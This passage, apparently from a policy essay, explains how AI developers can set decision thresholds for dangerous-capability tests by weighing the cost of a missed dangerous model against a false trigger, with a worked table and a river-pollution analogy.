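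Wrongly listing a clean river as polluted can also harm the environment. The National Academies report that Ohio had listed 881 of its 5,000 river segments and expected to have the resources for only half of the clean-up plans it needed each year. With that shortage, every plan for a clean river delays one for a polluted river. A false trigger at an AI company could similarly occupy the security engineers and outside experts needed for a more dangerous model.

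The Environmental Caucus replied that a false listing costs little because confirmatory monitoring would come before any expensive plan. That is a good argument for a low first-stage trigger, but only where the expensive plan waits for confirmation.

The costs determine the cut-off once somebody states them. Let P be the probability, after the test, that the model is dangerous. Let M be the cost of missing a dangerous model and F the cost of a false trigger. Declaring a crossing is the cheaper choice when

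P × M ≥ (1 − P) × F

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false trigger, the developer should declare a crossing whenever P is at least 10%. To turn this into a score, suppose the true rate is either 45%, which is safe, or 55%, which is dangerous, and that both are equally likely before the test. Each solved task multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and each failed task divides them by the same amount.

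| Cost of a miss compared with a false trigger | Cut-off on 100 tasks | Cut-off on 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One ninth | 56 | 206 (52%) |
| Equal | 50 | 200 (50%) |
| 9 times | 45 | 195 (49%) |
| 100 times | 39 | 189 (47%) |

In this example, a developer that insists on a cut-off of 56 is treating a false trigger as nine times as bad as a miss. The two starting assumptions in the statisticians' dispute also imply judgments about how bad each error is. Presuming that the model is below the threshold, with a cut-off of 59, makes sense if a false trigger is about 30 times as bad as a miss, and presuming that it is above makes sense if the reverse is true. For a model that might help someone cause mass deaths, the view that a miss is far worse seems much closer to the truth, at least when the response to a trigger is a few weeks of restricted access.

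F depends on what the developer does when the trigger is reached. Extra monitoring causes little disruption, so it can start at a low score, while halting development for months should require a higher one. M depends on how the model is released. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can add safeguards after discovering a miss, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. The trigger should therefore be lower before a public release of the weights.

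The cut-off also depends on the probability, before the test, that a model is dangerous. If missing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as a false alarm, but only one in ten models at this stage is dangerous, the cut-off rises from 45 back to 50. Developers could estimate that probability by recording how many first-stage alerts the fuller study later confirms.

The harm from a false trigger should be fairly easy to measure. For each alert, the developer could record how long the restrictions lasted, what revenue and research it lost, what useful work its customers couldn't do, and whether a competitor released a similar model with weaker safeguards in the meantime. An estimate in dollars or weeks would help set a trigger far more than OpenAI's general statement that its September pause was costly.

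The harm from a miss is much harder to estimate because the worst outcomes may never have happened, but some parts of it can be studied. Trials with and without the model can show how much it helps people carry out harmful work. Records of misuse can show how soon attackers exploit a new ability, and exercises can show how quickly the developer could detect a miss and restrict the model. Multiplying the monthly chance of serious harm by the number of months before detection would give a rough lower estimate of the expected damage.

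A rough estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false trigger may be enough if the test is good. On 100 tasks, someone who thinks a miss is as bad as a false trigger and someone who thinks it is 100 times worse will want cut-offs 11 points apart. On 400 tasks, their cut-offs will be less than 3 points apart, and many models will score outside that range, where both cut-offs give the same result. Developers that can't agree on the estimate can therefore make it matter less by paying for more tasks.
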